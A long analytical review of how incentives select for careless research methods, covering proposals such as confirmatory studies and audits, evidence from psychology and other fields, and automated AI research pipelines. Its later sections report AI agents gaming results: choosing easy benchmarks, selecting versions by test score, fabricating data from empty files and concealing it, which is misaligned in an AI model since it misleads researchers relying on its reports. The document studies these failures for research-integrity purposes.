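Mogil and Macleod proposed in 2017 that papers on disease treatments tested in animals should include a large confirmatory study by an independent lab. This study would follow a plan set out in advance, use about six times as many animals as usual and require a significance level of 1% instead of 5%. Labs could explore much more freely beforehand, without having to reach statistical significance in each experiment.

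Mogil and Macleod expect this freedom to make researchers more careful. Researchers who cut corners or pick out favorable data now waste the time of others who follow up their false leads, but under the new system they would reduce their own chances of passing the final test. They would therefore have a reason to run experiments early on that could prove them wrong.

The two-lab comparison supports only part of this. Suppose every true finding passes the confirmatory study, every false one fails, and labs earn credit only for findings that pass. (Proof checkers come close to this in formal mathematics, including mathematics written by AI systems.) The careless lab still leads by 1.6 to 1 because it works faster, earning credit for 0.08 true positives per unit of time against the careful lab's 0.05.

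The less careful lab no longer gets credit for its false claims, but it isn't penalized for them either. It submits everything that looks positive and relies on the check to filter out false claims, while the careful lab does that filtering itself. Over 100 time steps, the less careful lab submits 68 claims and has 8 confirmed, while the careful lab submits about 8 and has 5 confirmed. Careful methods still die out under this policy, even though every published result is true.

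If checking is free, it is hard to see what is wrong with that, since the careless lab contributes more true results. But somebody has to run the confirmatory studies, and the careless lab uses 8.5 of them for every confirmed result, compared with about 1.6 for the careful lab. Suppose each lab pays a fraction s of the value of a confirmed result for every claim it submits. The careful lab then comes out ahead if

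0.05 − 0.078s > 0.08 − 0.68s

which requires s to be more than about 5%. To make an effort of 75 more profitable than any other level, the charge has to be about 19%. These thresholds, too, are calculations from the 2016 equations.

A charge for submitting has some advantages over a penalty for being wrong. Labs pay it on every claim, so it doesn't depend on luck, and a careful lab never faces a sudden loss that ends its career. It is also easy to set sensibly, because if labs pay what the check costs, careless labs win only when checking is so cheap that careless exploration is the better way to find true results. Large animal studies are presumably not that cheap. In *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021) study a related problem, in which scientists know more than journals do about the quality of their papers. They find several mechanisms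 that can keep submission honest.

Mogil and Macleod's prediction depends on who pays for the confirmatory study. They suggest that confirmatory labs might receive service fees, authorship or both, and that governments and companies might provide dedicated grants. If the original lab pays the fee from its own budget, careless work becomes expensive. But if a separate grant covers every study, the lab loses little by submitting a weak claim and may do best by submitting as many as it can.

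Limited capacity could have the same effect as a fee. If confirmatory labs accept at most 42 claims from each lab per 100 time steps, the careless lab gets about 5 confirmed, the same as the careful lab. With a limit of 10, the careless lab gets only about 1 confirmed. It would then have good reason to test its claims more thoroughly before submitting them, which is what Mogil and Macleod hope for.

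Real confirmatory studies are sometimes wrong too, so the reliability of the record still depends partly on the original labs. Suppose confirmatory studies detect 80% of true effects and wrongly confirm 1% of false ones. About 9% of confirmed results from careless labs would be false, compared with 0.7% of those from careful labs. Both figures are far below the 88% and 36% expected with no check. But a community that let its labs become careless would be relying on the confirmatory studies staying good, and the people who run those studies face incentives of their own.

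### Random audits

Replication tests one result at a time, so a careless lab can pass by luck, whereas an audit of the lab's whole record leaves less to chance. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* adds such audits to the 2016 simulation. At regular intervals, auditors randomly choose one lab that has published at least 50 papers and has never been audited. They learn its exact false positive rate and close the lab if that rate is above 5% and in the worst third of the community. The audited lab, its parent and its offspring also raise their effort by 5 units, on the assumption that they fear being next or learn from the experience.

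Without audits, only 0.2% of simulations avoided a collapse in effort. When auditors examined 1.35% of all papers, 71% of simulations avoided it, and when they examined 1.94%, 95% of simulations did. Barnett and colleagues estimated the cost of auditing at the higher rate at $169 per published paper, or $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, excluding setup and running costs.

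The closures contributed nothing to this success. When auditors closed no labs, 90% of simulations avoided collapse at the lower audit rate, more than with closures. When closures continued but nobody raised their effort afterwards, 0.4% avoided collapse, about the same as with no audits. The result therefore depends on the assumption that audited labs and their relatives become more careful.

One new lab starts in each time step, so an audit every 75 steps (the 1.35% rate) reaches about one lab in 75, and a careless lab will almost certainly escape. But ordinary changes in effort are small and rare in this model. They affect one new lab in a hundred, by about one unit, and lower effort as often as they raise it. A few 5-unit increases from audits can easily outweigh them, particularly near the starting effort of 75, where being slightly less careful brings very little advantage. The audits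 seem to work more by repeatedly raising effort in the community than by removing the advantage of carelessness.

That would explain why audits fail in communities that are already less careful. When labs started at an effort of 50, which corresponds to a false positive rate of only about 7%, audits at the 1.35% rate never prevented collapse. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real science may already be in this position and might need far more audits. Requiring too much improvement also backfired. When audited labs and their relatives raised their effort by 10 units, they published so much less that competitors displaced them, and only 9% of simulations avoided collapse, compared with all of them when the increase was 1 unit.

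Barnett and colleagues assume that auditors can see a lab's false positive rate, and they call this their most questionable assumption. Auditors would need to know which of the lab's findings are false, and often nobody does, because journals rarely publish the negative studies that would show it. Random errors of about 20% in the auditors' counts did no harm in the simulation, but that assumes the auditors are right on average, which may not hold if they can't tell false findings from true ones.

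They therefore also simulated auditors who count visible mistakes instead. Real auditors could look for contaminated cell lines, for example, or trials that report different outcomes from those in their protocols. With these audits, 53% of simulations avoided collapse, and the number of false positives per 100 papers fell from 30 to 12. But in this version only false findings contained visible mistakes, and a quarter of them did, so counting mistakes was an indirect way to count false findings. Barnett and colleagues note that true findings would contain some mistakes too. Labs would also learn what auditors look for. A lab can report the outcomes it promised and use clean cell lines while still trying one analysis after another until something works, and auditors may find nothing wrong in its published papers.

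## What the record of human science shows

Nobody can see a real lab's false positive rate, though auditors could in the simulations by Barnett and colleagues. To study whether rigor has changed, researchers instead track things they can count, such as sample sizes, p-values, successful replications and papers with positive results. Most of this evidence comes from psychology and nearby fields, and all of these measures can change for reasons unrelated to rigor.

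### Sixty years of low power

The 2016 paper includes a review of statistical power alongside the model. Smaldino and McElreath took 25 reviews covering 1960 to 1984 from two older meta-analyses, then found 19 newer ones among papers that cited one of those meta-analyses. The 44 reviews cover papers published between 1960 and 2011, mostly in the social and behavioral sciences.

Because a study's power depends on the size of the effect, the comparison used power to detect a small one, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. Average power was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times in four. By standard formulas, a study with about 80 people in each group has this much power, and it would need about 390 in each to reach 0.8. Power showed no visible trend over time, and the year accounted for about 0.1% of its variation.

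The psychologist Jacob Cohen called for higher statistical power in 1962, and others repeated the call for decades without any detectable effect. Smaldino and McElreath take this as a sign that incentives influence researchers more than advice does.

But their model predicts that power should decline, not stay flat. Perhaps the decline had already ended by 1960, or the calls for better methods happened to cancel it out. Or perhaps researchers chose sample sizes by habit, and selection had little effect on them. The data also can't rule out a modest trend, since with 44 points the true correlation with time could be as large as about 0.3 in either direction.

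Power is also the wrong quantity for testing the model's main result, a rising false positive rate. Reviews of power assume that this rate is 5%, so they would miss the rise. Low power fits better with models like Braganza's, in which small samples are more profitable. The review shows that a well-known weakness can persist for half a century, but it can't show why this one did.

### Stronger p-values in psychology

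A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Most journals treat values below .05 as significant. Among studies with 80% power, only about 26% of significant results should fall between .01 and .05, compared with 80% when the hypothesis is false and researchers run a single honest test. A large share of values just under .05 is therefore a bad sign.

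In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (2025), Paul Bogdan analyzed p-values from 240,355 psychology papers published between 2004 and 2024. He calls significant p-values of .01 or more "fragile". Their share of significant p-values fell from 32% in 2004–2011 to just over 26% in 2024, with declines in every subfield. To test this measure, he used the fragile share in each of 113 papers to predict whether its replication had succeeded, and was right 63.7% of the time. That accuracy is too low for judging a single paper but can still be useful for tracking thousands.

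If all these studies had been alike and honestly reported, the change would correspond to a rise in power from about 73% to 80%. Those figures are much higher than the 24% in the 2016 review because that figure is for small effects only, while Bogdan's p-values come from whatever effects psychologists chose to study, including large and obvious ones.

The improvement most likely came from larger samples, which quickly became common after about 2015. Bogdan credits the reforms that followed the replication crisis, the period in the 2010s when many well-known psychology findings failed to replicate. He also notes that online recruitment platforms made participants easier to find. This kind of rigor therefore took less effort, and samples could have grown even if incentives had stayed the same. A field can also improve its p-values by running more surveys, which tend to produce strong p-values,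 while studies of infants, hormones or brain activity tend to produce fragile ones.

Stronger p-values are better evidence of rising power than of falling false positive rates, because a large sample can make a flaw in a study's design look like a highly significant effect. But power in psychology appears to have risen while researchers remained under pressure to publish, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this pressure always makes methods worse.

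### How many findings replicate

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of replicability, which covers more fields. The researchers tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when they weighted each paper equally. The rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions of success.

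True findings can fail to replicate, so a success rate of about one half need not mean that half of the original findings were false. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* describes a model in which 91% of significant findings are true. A minor variant of that model gives an expected replication rate of only 45%. One reason true findings fail to replicate is that published estimates tend to be too large. In Tyner and colleagues' study, the median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. The replications nearly always had enough power to detect the original effect, but by standard formulas, their median sample of 545 would detect a correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time.

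We can't tell how careful the original labs were from a replication rate, even a perfectly measured one, without knowing the base rate. The table gives the replication rates that the 2016 equations imply if replicators detect 80% of true effects and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones.

| | One hypothesis in ten is true | Half of hypotheses are true |
|---|---|---|
| Careful labs (e = 75) | 53% | 76% |
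| Careless labs (e = 1) | 14% | 46% |

The observed 49% lies between the rate for careful labs that test unlikely hypotheses and the rate for careless labs that test likely ones. It is far above 14%, so if the base rate is one in ten, these fields have not declined to the lowest level in the 2016 model. If the base rate is one half, they could already be there. The careless lab's false positive rate of 67% is high but has some support. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) cites work by Simmons and colleagues in which undisclosed flexibility in analysis raised a nominal rate of 5% to about 60%.

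Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replicability by year of publication (P = 0.14), but a sample of 164 papers over ten years could reveal only a large change. The Open Science Collaboration replicated 36 of 97 psychology results (about 37%) in 2015, and Tyner and colleagues replicated 49% of their 58 psychology papers. This difference is weak evidence of a change because the two projects drew on different sets of journals, and cost and feasibility affected which studies Tyner's team could repeat.

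Comparing fields could test Stewart and Plotkin's claim that good theory sustains rigor, but the replication rates of the six disciplines count at most slightly against it. Economics relies on formal theory more than most social sciences do, yet it had the lowest rate, 42.5%, while education had the highest, 63.1%. These figures come from 24 economics papers and 13 education papers. The margin of error for economics alone is about 20 percentage points either way, and the differences between disciplines were not statistically significant.

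### More positive results than there should be

In the 2016 model, positive results become more common as labs become careless. A study by Fanelli, summarized in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), found a similar rise in over 4,600 papers published between 1990 and 2007. The share reporting positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. But journals may have become less willing to publish negative results, or authors may have become better at presenting mixed results as successes. Scientists did change how they describe their work. Smaldino and McElreath cite a count in which the words "innovative," "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 25 times as frequent in biomedical abstracts between 1974 and 2014.

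Sometimes reviewers can see the careless step directly. McGreivy and Hakim examined 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak versions of the standard methods.

Registered Reports offer a better comparison, because journals accept them before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) found that in psychology, the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports.

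If selective publication explained the whole gap, negative results would be only about 3% as likely to be published as positive ones. That is well below the 20% needed in Nissen and colleagues' model to keep false claims from becoming accepted as facts. If selective publication explained none of the gap, about 93% of the hypotheses that fail in Registered Reports would have to succeed in ordinary papers, through flexible analysis or hypotheses written after the results were known. The 3% and 93% figures assume that both kinds of paper test equally plausible hypotheses. Selective publication seems likelier to account for most of the gap, but both explanations probably contribute.

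The hypotheses may not have been equally plausible, though. Researchers might prefer Registered Reports for claims they doubt, since they can publish whatever they find. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) points out that Scheel and colleagues did not match the papers by journal or topic. She matched each of 170 Registered Reports to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, with topic and design as similar as possible. The Registered Reports still supported fewer of their hypotheses. They also more often came with shared data and materials, and scored better on some signs of careful method.

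The gap was smaller in sport and exercise science. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Registered Reports with 59 ordinary papers from the same journals and years. Across all hypotheses, the support rate was 54% in the Registered Reports and 79% in the ordinary papers. For first hypotheses alone, the rates were 70% and 86%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .095). If selective publication explained the whole difference across all hypotheses, negative results would be about 31% as likely to be published as positive ones, ten times the figure for psychology.

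The share of ordinary papers that support their hypotheses also varies between surveys. *The Uptake of Preregistration* surveyed 2,006 sports science articles and found that only 55.5% of the 1,206 that stated a hypothesis supported it. Only a tenth of the 2,006 were preregistered, so most were ordinary papers, yet the support rate was close to the one Tsai and colleagues found for Registered Reports. Differences in sampling or coding can evidently be as large as the effect under study, so trends that combine several surveys deserve suspicion.

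Preregistration alone seems to do less. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered ones reported power analyses more often, but they did not have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. This fits the view that selective publication causes most of the excess, because preregistration leaves journals free to reject negative results. But the comparison could also miss some selective reporting, because the share of positive results was based only on hypotheses that could be matched to a published result. Negative results that authors left out would not count.

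Researchers also depart from their plans. Peter Clayson's team, whose work appears in The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, studied preregistered brain-recording research, including Registered Reports. Of 92 studies that led to published papers, only 15 followed their plans completely. On average, the papers matched 60% of the planned details. Clayson thinks most of the deviations come from lack of time rather than dishonesty. Nobody knows how much they affect the results.

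By late 2021, more than 300 journals offered Registered Reports, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigor and about equal for novelty and creativity. But researchers who choose the format may have been more careful to begin with, so this evidence does not yet show that it makes a given lab more careful. Nor does it show that labs using the format train more of the next generation of scientists.

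### Whether weaker work is rewarded

The 2016 argument depends on careless labs being more successful, and the evidence for that has changed over time. Bogdan cites four studies based mostly on papers from before 2017. Two of them found that journals with higher impact factors tend to publish less robust findings. The other two, Schafmeister (2021) and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), found that replicable papers had no citation advantage.

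In his own, newer data, Bogdan found that prominent journals used to publish weaker results than other journals but now mostly publish strong ones. Among papers from 2020 to 2024, those in which less than 10% of the p-values were fragile received 22% more citations per year than those in which more than 60% were. If labs competed for citations, that advantage would make up for publishing up to 18% fewer papers. But hiring committees may still count papers, and a paper with strong p-values may attract citations because the effect is large, not because the lab was careful.

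Universities show the opposite pattern. The share of p-values that are fragile is expected to be about 3.5 percentage points higher at the world's top-ranked university than at the one ranked 1,000th, and this gap has hardly changed since the replication crisis. Smaldino and McElreath note that a small number of elite universities train most new tenure-track professors, so if students inherit methods, they inherit them mainly from places with slightly weaker results. Bogdan traces about two thirds of the gap to what these universities study. They favor expensive clinical and biological research, in which large samples are hard to get even for careful labs.

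None of these studies compares productive researchers with less productive ones, which would be the most direct test. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It reanalyzed published finance claims based on natural experiments that many papers had reused. The share of claims supported was 3.7 percentage points lower for each one-unit increase in a paper's repeat-author count (p = 0.029). If a high count indicates authors who produce many such papers, the finding fits the idea that higher output means less rigor. But the share of results with the published sign was also lower for experiments that more papers had already used. Perhaps researchers test the most plausible hypotheses first, and the authors who return most often are left with weaker ones.

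A preference for positive results is easier to find than a preference for careless methods. O'Mahony found that papers with more positive findings received more citations, among both Registered Reports and ordinary papers. But Registered Reports as a group had about as many citations as ordinary papers. A careful study with null results may still earn less credit, but choosing the more careful format doesn't appear to reduce citations.

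### What errors cost their authors

Smaldino and McElreath cite research showing that retractions can substantially reduce citations to an author's earlier work. But a retraction is much more serious than a failed replication, and most false positives never lead to one. Authors often dispute failed replications, and other researchers keep citing discredited findings because they are unaware of the problem. Schafmeister's result suggests that a failed replication has little effect on the original paper's citations. Smaldino and McElreath's penalty of 100 papers is therefore far harsher than any penalty these studies have found.

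A failed replication could lose a researcher a job offer or an invitation without changing how often others cite the paper, but there seems to be little systematic evidence about this. Funders may not be able to penalize failure even if they want to. When Sobkowicz asked funding agencies how many of their projects had failed to deliver the promised breakthroughs, they either answered "none" or said they don't provide such information. This is anecdotal, and an honest project can easily fall short of a breakthrough. But if an agency records nearly every project as a success, it can't use those records to favor careful labs.

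### Whether students inherit methods

Inheritance is the premise with the least direct evidence. Smaldino and McElreath don't measure how closely students' methods resemble their mentors'. If the resemblance is weak, selection will change a field slowly even when careless labs have a large advantage.

Vankov and colleagues found that many psychologists misunderstand statistical concepts such as power. As indirect evidence of selection, Smaldino and McElreath observe that the common misunderstandings all seem to make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that would harm a career are much rarer. One would expect this pattern if selection had removed the misunderstandings that harm careers. But researchers also tend to question a method more when it gives them a disappointing answer, and this alone could produce the same pattern within a single career.

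The speed of psychology's recent improvement suggests that inheritance isn't the main way methods change. Sample sizes rose quickly after about 2015, too soon for a new generation of labs to have replaced the old one. Many established researchers must have adjusted their behavior, in Wu and colleagues' terms, whether because journals demanded it, critics embarrassed them or participants had become cheaper to recruit. That is good news for reformers, who don't have to wait for a generation to retire, but methods could get worse just as quickly if the incentives changed back.

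Researchers could test inheritance directly by linking papers to records of who supervised whom, then checking whether students' p-values resemble their advisers' more than those of other people in the same subfield. Bogdan's public data set would be a reasonable place to start. Separating the effects of methods from those of topics would be hard, because students often study what their advisers study, and some topics produce fragile p-values however careful the lab is.

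## What automated research pipelines select for

An automated research pipeline is a system of AI agents that carries research from hypothesis to written result with little human work. Methods are easier to trace from one copy of a program to the next than from supervisor to student. If developers keep the pipelines whose papers do best, the argument in "The Natural Selection of Bad Science" (2016) could apply to software too, provided its premises hold there.

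### How a pipeline produces a paper

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with several universities, is one of the best documented automated research pipelines. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model proposes machine learning research ideas, each with an experiment plan, and searches the literature to discard ideas too close to existing work. It then writes and runs code, drafts a paper from its notes and plots, and passes the paper to an automated reviewer, a language model that scores papers in place of a human referee.

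The first version ran its experiments in a fixed order, starting from code that people had written. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, replaced this with a tree search, which tries several versions of an experiment at once:

1. A language model writes a plan and code for each version, and the system runs the code.
2. If the code crashes, or a second model finds fault with the plots, the system marks the version as buggy and may repair it later.
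3. A language model compares the working versions by their performance, the course of their training and the quality of their plots. The system then develops the best ones further.
4. The search goes through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests of which components matter. The best version from each stage is the starting point for the next.

At the end of each stage, the system also reruns the best version with different random seeds to see how much its results vary. These seeds are numbers that determine the chance elements of a training run.

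Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine learning conference. People chose the three ideas from about 40, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript from each set of runs. One paper scored 6.33 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance, but it was withdrawn as agreed beforehand.

### Selection within a run and between runs

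The tree search selects among results within a single run. This can make false positives in the final paper more likely, as when a researcher reports the best of many analyses. But the next run starts from scratch, so this selection alone doesn't make the pipeline less rigorous over time.

Rigor can decay only if selection also acts on things that later runs reuse, such as prompts, the agents' code and the underlying language models. This happens, for example, when a prompt is chosen because it produced better-scoring papers. Picking the best of several manuscripts is not enough, because the runs differ only in their random seeds and nothing about the winner carries over.

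Lu and colleagues used their automated reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist and found that papers scored higher with newer models and with more computing power per paper. A developer who kept the highest-scoring version each time would be selecting on review scores, much as a hiring committee selects on publications. There is little public evidence about how developers decide what to keep, so the strength of this selection is unknown.

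### What is inherited

Inheritance is the premise that holds most clearly. Within a run, each new version of an experiment starts from its parent's code, so a mistake in how an early version divides its data can pass to all its descendants. Between runs, prompts and program code carry over unchanged unless somebody edits them. Yamada and colleagues also released their code, which lets other groups copy the whole design.

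Exact copying doesn't by itself make methods worse. Developers change pipelines on purpose, not at random as in the 2016 model, and can add a safeguard to every copy at once or remove one that slows the system down.

Developers don't control every part of a pipeline. When Ziming Luo's team audited The AI Scientist-v2, they had to replace the model that writes its code because the provider had retired the original. If a pipeline's rigor depends partly on its language model, replacing the model can change that rigor without anyone having selected for the change.

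### What counts as success: the audit by Luo and colleagues

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about what the search within a run rewards. This audit tested the open-source pipelines The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory for four kinds of flawed practice. It used an invented research task that the language models could not have seen in training. Each example is a sequence of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red fourth symbol and an even number of squares.

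Luo and colleagues built 20 benchmarks, each a version of the task, in five tiers of difficulty. They gave the benchmarks meaningless names, shuffled their order in every run and listed a best previous score for each, with lower scores for harder ones. Each system had to choose four, and could get higher scores by choosing easy ones.

A machine learning system should never learn from the test data used to judge it, an error called data leakage. To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that has learned the true rule then scores 80% or 70%, and a clearly higher score suggests that the system has seen the test answers or changed the data.

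Luo and colleagues tested the systems for metric misuse by letting them choose between two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, or report both. One measure gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, the other to sequences with many different colors. The researchers mislabeled some test sequences so that accuracy looked worse on one measure, then checked whether the systems reported only the other. They also varied which measure the instructions listed first.

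One check for post hoc selection used five versions of an experiment from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on every measure. The test scores were then reversed, but not the training and validation results, so the version that had done worst in development now had the best test score. A system that ignores test scores when choosing a version should make the same choices as before.

| Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist-v2 |
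|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | Chose the first four listed in 82% of runs that made a choice (80% when no previous scores were shown) | Took 47% of its choices from the easiest tier (18% when no previous scores were shown) |
| Data leakage | No sign of learning from test data; in 2 of 20 runs, used part of the data or made up new data | No sign of learning from test data; in 5 of 20 runs, used part of the data or made up new data |
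| Metric misuse | Reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs that listed it first, and both measures in 17 of 20 that listed it second | Reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs |
| Post hoc selection | Chose the version that did worst in development in 10% of trials after the reversal, up from 1% | Chose it in 49% of trials, up from 0% |

Not all of these flaws are the kind that selection on output would produce. Agent Laboratory's habit of taking the first four benchmarks is arbitrary, and gives it no advantage when the order is random. Its choice of measure also depended mostly on the order in the instructions. It reported only the shape measure even when that one looked worse. (In three runs that listed the color measure first, it reported only the more flattering shape measure, but three runs are too few to show a pattern.)

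The AI Scientist-v2's preference for easy benchmarks is more worrying because it appeared only when the system could see previous scores. But only about a third of its 1,000 research ideas named any benchmarks, and a system might choose benchmarks with high scores because they look well established rather than because they are easy.

The leakage results are better than they might have been, but the test gave each system data that was already split into training and test sets. A pipeline that makes its own data can leak information without peeking at the test set. Yamada and colleagues found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets in the paper that passed workshop review. Three of The AI Scientist-v2's runs in the audit reported 100% accuracy, which was impossible on the full data provided. Luo and colleagues traced such scores to data that the system had cut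 down or made up, sometimes without disclosing it in the paper.

The post hoc selection test matters most here. In both systems, test scores influenced which version was developed or reported, and their influence was heavy in The AI Scientist-v2. Success within a run therefore means apparent performance, so the premise holds for these two systems.

The experiment is somewhat artificial, since real versions rarely do badly in development and very well on the test data. Developers could also fix the fault by hiding test scores from the model that compares versions. This would be much easier than reforming a human field, because no scientist's incentives would have to change.

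The closest thing a research agent has to a career, from one run to the next, is its score from a reviewer or a benchmark. According to *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026), benchmarks for research agents mostly measure whether the agent completes its task, and leave research integrity largely unexamined. If developers use such benchmarks to choose between agents, being more careful gives an agent no advantage unless it also helps the agent complete its task.

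### What the finished paper hides

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect these flaws afterwards. For each kind of flaw, they collected 200 research projects, half with the flaw and half without, and inserted flaws by hand where natural examples were rare. The model judged each project either from the paper alone or from the paper with the code and the logs of everything the system had done.

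In the audit's journal version, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, put its accuracy at 53.7% with the paper alone, barely better than a coin toss. With logs and code it was 81.5%. The preprint used an earlier set of results, with lower totals of 51.4% and 74.0%, but gives figures for each flaw:

| Flaw | Accuracy from paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
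|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Detection of data leakage improved most, presumably because the code shows how a system divided its data. This is consistent with the accepted workshop paper, which reviewers scored 6, 7 and 6. Yamada and colleagues found the overlap between its training and test data only when they examined the code.

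An auditor with about 80% accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms if flaws are rare. In the preprint, the auditor with full records caught 78% of flawed projects but also flagged 30% of sound ones. If one project in ten had a given flaw, only about 23% of the flagged projects would have it. The logs make careful checking possible, but it is not yet reliable.

These results are also relevant to selection between runs. If a developer's reviewer sees only finished papers, it can't tell which pipelines chose their results after seeing the test scores, so it will tend to favor whichever has the more impressive results.

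### What rigor costs in compute and time

Automated pipelines are faster and cheaper than human labs. Jeff Clune, one of The AI Scientist's developers, estimated that it produced a passable paper for around $140, and Scientific American reports that this took under 15 hours. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) cites another system, FARS, that completed 100 papers in 228 hours at an average of $1,040 each.

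A pipeline can repeat an experiment with several random seeds at the same time, so care needn't cause much delay. It still costs money, and it reduces output more when experiments make up more of a paper's cost. If experiments are 20% of the cost, running them with five seeds instead of one raises the total by 80%, so a fixed budget pays for 44% fewer papers. By the selection condition, the practice would spread only if credit per paper rose by more than 80%. If experiments are 80% of the cost, credit per paper would have to rise to more than 4.2 times its original level.

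The premise that rigor reduces output therefore holds, but it appears that no one has published measurements of how steeply a pipeline's output falls as it becomes more careful. Shortcuts do occur. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of several attempts at autonomous research, reports experiments run with a single seed. When Agent Laboratory made up a data set during the audit, the reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping.

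The AI Scientist-v2 partly removes the reward for speed. Each run has a fixed computing budget. If the main experiments finish much faster than planned, the system suggests making them more complex, and it can't use the saved time to write another paper. But quick experiments still let the search try more versions before the budget runs out.

That makes it harder to interpret Lu and colleagues' finding that more computing power brings higher review scores. The extra computing could allow better experiments or just give the search more chances to get lucky. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the system scores each one on its own random sample of 1,000 test examples. The best score will be about 2.7 percentage points too high on average, and with 100 versions the excess grows to about 3.6 points. The excess is smaller when all versions face the same examples, as they usually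 do, because their scores tend to err in the same direction. Testing more versions makes overstated results more likely, while using the same amount of computing to repeat runs with different random seeds makes them less likely.

### Whether a negative result earns anything

The workshop paper that passed review reported that its proposed training method brought no significant improvement. But the workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invites negative results and accepts about 70% of submissions, so its decision is weak evidence about how other venues would treat a pipeline's negative results.

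Pipelines sometimes write up failures. In 9 of the 20 leakage runs, Agent Laboratory reported a test accuracy below 60% on a task where guessing would give 50%. Within The AI Scientist-v2's search, however, a version that shows no improvement is at a disadvantage because the model compares versions partly on performance. Whether negative results help or harm a pipeline between runs is unknown.

Yang and colleagues tested a harder case, studies that can't be done at all. They gave seven language models 33 tasks each, for 231 runs in total. Every task contained an obstacle that made honest completion impossible, such as a data file with column headings and no data. The agent could run code and write files, and it could either submit a report or give the only correct response, which was to stop and explain the problem.

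Yang and colleagues read the reports and records themselves and found clear misconduct in 36 runs, or 15.6%. The share rose to 34.2% when they included reports that were unsound but did not amount to misconduct. In one run, Claude 4.6 Sonnet received an empty file of sensor readings, reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that a shop's advertising budget depended on its previous sales, which made a simple estimate of advertising's effect unreliable. It made that estimate anyway and reported a return of about 1,099%.

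The models did best where the rules of data science are explicit. None used the test data for training or chose metrics to make their results look better, which agrees with the audit of the two pipelines. They did worst when a task forbade the easy approach (problems in 95% of runs) or lacked data (81%).

All seven models ran in the same simple agent with the same instructions, but the number of tasks with misconduct ranged from 1 of 33 for Claude to 12 of 33 for Kimi 2.5 Pro. Part of a pipeline's rigor therefore seems to depend on the model. A developer who chooses a model for its productivity also gets its level of honesty, which the developer may not have measured.

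Since every task was a trap, these rates don't show how often agents fabricate results in ordinary research. Each kind of trap had only three tasks, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much their raters agreed. A full pipeline with its own checks might do better than their simple agent, or its added steps might make the problem harder to detect.

Their experiment with the instructions is more informative about selection. The original instructions forbade the agent to stop, ask for help or report failure. Yang and colleagues ran the missing-data tasks 63 times with these instructions and 63 times without them:

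| | With pressure to finish | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the report with made-up data | 36 of 63 (57%) | 35 of 63 (56%) |
| Did not disclose the made-up data | 13 of 63 (21%) | 2 of 63 (3%) |

(Yang and colleagues also write that every model made up data in every missing-data task, but their own counts contradict this.)

Removing the pressure made the agents more honest about inventing data but did not make them invent it less often. Yang and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for continuing and counts stopping as failure.

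Later runs inherit instructions from earlier ones. If developers counted only completed reports, the two sets of instructions would do about equally well on these tasks, and selection would hardly favor concealment. But if a reviewer marked down reports that admitted to using made-up data, the instructions that led to concealment would score higher. Punishing only the errors that an agent admits could therefore make later runs less honest.

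### When the literature leaves out failures

Pipelines also depend on the negative results of human researchers, most of which are never published. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that systems that train on the published literature or search it for ideas learn from a record that makes hypotheses look far more successful than they are. These systems then produce papers that may enter the record used by later systems.

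Chauhan measures the distortion with a "null result gap", the share of published claims presented as successful minus the share that are true or would replicate. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56. The estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

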